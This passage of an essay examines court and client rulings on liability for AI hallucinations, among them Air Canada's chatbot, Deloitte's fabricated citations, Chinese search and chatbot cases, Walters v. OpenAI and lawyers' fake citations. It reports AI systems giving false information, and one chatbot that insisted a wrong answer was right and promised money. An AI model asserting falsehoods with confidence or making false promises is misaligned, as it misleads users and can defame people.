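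People without professional duties can also be liable for what they publish. In Hangzhou, China, a blogger posted an AI-written article that described an unrelated business as an important subsidiary of a well-known company. The company sued. The court found that he had published for profit, knew that the text came from AI and might be false, and had neither reviewed it nor clearly labelled it. He had to publish a statement and pay 30,000 yuan, according to a Workers' Daily article republished by the Securities Times (2026) as *AI Hallucinations Make Things Up with a Straight Face. Who Is Liable?*

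### An airline and a consultancy

Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested that customers could apply for its reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference. Moffatt claimed $880.

In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which settles small claims, ruled on whether Air Canada had negligently misrepresented its procedure. The tribunal, quoted in Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*, described one of the airline's defences as in effect a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". It rejected that defence. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* explains that the tribunal held that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and was responsible for everything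 on its website, whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The ruling fits the company view of assertion, and this is the kind of case that suits that view best.

Air Canada's better defence was that Moffatt could have checked the chatbot's answer. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the chatbot's message included a link to a page with the correct rule. But if the airline is equally responsible for its chatbot and its web pages, a customer has no obvious reason to trust one over the other. Air Canada could also keep the two consistent much more easily than every customer could compare them.

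The Australian branch of Deloitte, a large consulting and accounting firm, had to answer to a client rather than a court. In October 2025 it emerged that a report Deloitte wrote for the government cited academic papers and a court judgment that did not exist. Deloitte removed 14 of the 141 references, resubmitted the report and refunded part of its fee, as Jeong recounts.

We can't tell from a firm's refund who inside it failed to check the references. The firm took the blame for its employees, which is the opposite of a moral crumple zone.

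### When the provider has to answer

Companies that run AI models have had mixed results in court. Two Chinese cases show the contrast.

In the first case, a person named Li looked up their own name in a search company's app. The app suggested a search for the length of Li's prison sentence, and its AI answer falsely stated, beside Li's photograph, that Li had received three years in prison for causing an explosion. Li complained by email without success and then sued. The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court ruled that the company had damaged Li's reputation and ordered it to apologise in writing.

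In the second, a user named Liang noticed that a chatbot had given wrong information about a university. The chatbot insisted that it was right and promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Liang sued for the money, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim. Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* summarises the court's reasons. A chatbot is not a legal person, so its promise did not bind the company. The chatbot is a service, so the company is liable only if it was at fault, whereas a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without fault. The company had warned users about errors and taken measures to reduce them, and Liang had suffered no actual harm.

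The Hangzhou court also thought that existing technology did not allow a company to verify everything its model writes. The Nanjing court held the search company to a higher standard because the company had actively combined and processed the information and displayed it to the public, which made it a producer and publisher of content. A commentary in the Securities Times article reconciles the rulings by arguing that a provider's duty should match how much control it has and how deeply it processes information.

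That explanation doesn't separate the cases very well, because a chatbot processes information at least as deeply as an AI search summary does. It seems more important that Li was the subject of the false claim, whereas Liang received a wrong answer, recognised it as wrong and lost nothing. A warning that AI can make mistakes cautions readers but does little for the person they are reading about.

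An American case had some features of both. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and got a false summary in which the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and Riehl had not believed the claim. Like Li, Walters was the subject of the falsehood, but it had reached only Riehl, who checked it.

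In Germany, the campaign group Campact complained that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had damaged the group's credibility with a false answer. In October 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court announced a temporary injunction against repeating the statement. An injunction is a more modest remedy than damages because it stops a falsehood from spreading further without deciding who should pay for it.

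Cai concludes that courts increasingly hold AI providers responsible for managing the risk of hallucinations. These four rulings don't clearly show a trend, because the providers won two of them.

### Publishing, checking, warning and control

The courts applied different laws to different kinds of claim, but some of the same facts kept mattering:

| Case | Who presented the claim to others | Who could easily have checked it | Who had to answer |
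|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | the lawyers | the lawyers | the lawyers and their firm |
| Hangzhou blogger | the blogger | the blogger | the blogger |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | the airline | the airline, and the customer through a link | the airline |
| Nanjing search company | the company, to the public | Li, but few other readers | the company |
| Hangzhou chatbot | the provider, to one user | the user | nobody |
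| *Walters v. OpenAI* | OpenAI, to one journalist | the journalist | nobody |

Responsibility seems to have depended mostly on who published the claim. Whoever presented a false claim to a court, customers or the public had to answer for it, whether a person or an AI had written it. This fits the commitment account of assertion.

People who published false claims were judged much more harshly for not checking them when they could have than people who had only read them. The lawyers in *Mata* had no excuse because they could have searched a database in minutes, but Moffatt won despite being able to check by following a link.

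Warnings helped the Hangzhou provider and OpenAI show that they had taken care. They also weaken the position of a user who publishes without checking, since she can't claim she didn't know the text might be false. That was part of the case against the Hangzhou blogger.

The courts looked at control over what was done with the text, such as whether to file a brief, post an article or show a summary beside a photograph. None of them required anyone to have controlled the wording itself. If they had, Matthias's argument would have applied and nobody would have been liable.

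In the two cases where nobody had to answer, neither claimant proved any loss, so they are not clear examples of a responsibility gap. A harder case would be one in which someone believed a private answer, had no practical way to check it, and was seriously injured as a result. If the provider had tested the model properly and given a prominent warning, a court that requires fault might find nobody liable. A legislature could still decide that the provider, an insurance fund or the public should pay. Matthias thought societies already make such arrangements for accidents that are nobody's fault.

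### Does liability make people check?

Lawyers kept making the same mistake after the publicity around *Mata*. In Vaquill's count, the number of American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 by early October 2026. The programmer Simon Willison had expected the story to "inoculate" lawyers against the mistake. That was a reasonable hope at the time, but two years later Willison (2025) called it naive.

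At that pace, there will be about 465 by the end of this year, and the number will have roughly doubled since 2025, after growing almost fifteenfold the year before. Growth may have slowed because lawyers are learning, or because judges and opponents caught most of the easy cases earlier. We can't tell, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI. If AI use has grown faster than the number of cases, the average lawyer may be checking more carefully. The figures show only that the threat of penalties hasn't stopped the problem.

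Better technology hasn't stopped AI hallucinations in legal cases either. The barrister Matthew Lee knew of only two or three British cases in February 2025 and expected the problem to fade as AI improved. His *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) has since grown to 100 confirmed, suspected and disputed cases.

Even people who know the rules well can fail to check. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led the group in charge of AI at his own firm, which had written rules on its use and had given training to over 200 staff. He certainly knew that he was accountable. But after finding out that some of the quotations he had given the court were not real, he only took away the quotation marks, so his corrected version still misdescribed the cases. The court spared the firm and ordered him to pay $2,500 himself.

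We can learn little from the cases about whether lawyers *feel* answerable. Courts are more lenient with lawyers who admit their mistakes, so an apology to a judge is even weaker evidence of a person's feelings than an apology to a newspaper. The lawyer in *Mata* did ask the program that had invented the cases he cited whether they were real, which suggests that he felt some need to check.

Accountability probably does more good when people think about it before they decide, as they did in the 2000 experiment on automated aids and in the one by Tao and colleagues. A fine imposed three months after a filing comes too late to improve that brief, though it may improve the next one.

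Some courts now try to address this question before an error occurs. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined and suspended lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) and imposed a certification requirement on their firm for two years, according to Vaquill. The Fifth Circuit considered a general certification rule but decided against it. Nobody seems to have measured whether certification works, and lawyers can sign a certificate without thinking, just as they can a brief.

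Penalties can be worthwhile even if they change nobody's habits. A costs order repays an opponent who spent hours searching for cases that don't exist, and naming the misconduct in the judgment warns future clients. South Korea's court administration included both measures in its March 2026 proposals, along with referring lawyers for discipline.

### When checking costs more than the AI saves

It is fair to require most professionals to check AI text, even when the checks take longer than the AI saves, because much of the apparent saving comes from skipping work they always had to do. Suppose a brief takes a lawyer ten hours without AI, four of them spent reading cases. With AI she has a draft in one hour, an apparent saving of nine. If she then spends four hours reading the cases it cites, she still saves five. Her client and the court have always relied on her to do that reading.

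Sometimes checking an AI's output takes more work than the tool saves. A professional who has to verify the output can then do the task by hand, since the AI isn't useful for it. She can also vouch for less by saying plainly that she has not verified a summary. This would not have helped in *Mata*, because a court can't use a case that may not exist, but it is a reasonable way to share notes with a colleague. Jeong similarly recommends checking everything in documents that leave the company or affect people's rights, and only a sample of material for internal use.

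The duty is harder on people who have no good alternative to AI. In Lee's provisional classification, 64% of the British entries concern people or companies without a lawyer, and 18% concern lawyers. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may have to choose between an AI-written argument and none at all. She can usually check online whether a case exists, but judging whether it supports her argument takes training she doesn't have.

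It would be fair to expect the first of her and be more lenient about the second. Excusing her from both would shift the burden to her opponent, who may not be able to afford a lawyer either.

The woman who approves 200 letters a day has a better complaint. Her employer set the number, keeps the savings and could hire more reviewers. If reviewers don't have enough time to check, the duty should fall on whoever decided how much time they would have.

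Providers can make a similar argument about scale, since no company could verify millions of answers by hand. This is a good reason not to make them guarantee every sentence, but a much weaker excuse once someone has reported a particular error. Li's email identified one false claim about one person, and checking it would have cost the search company far less than a lawsuit.
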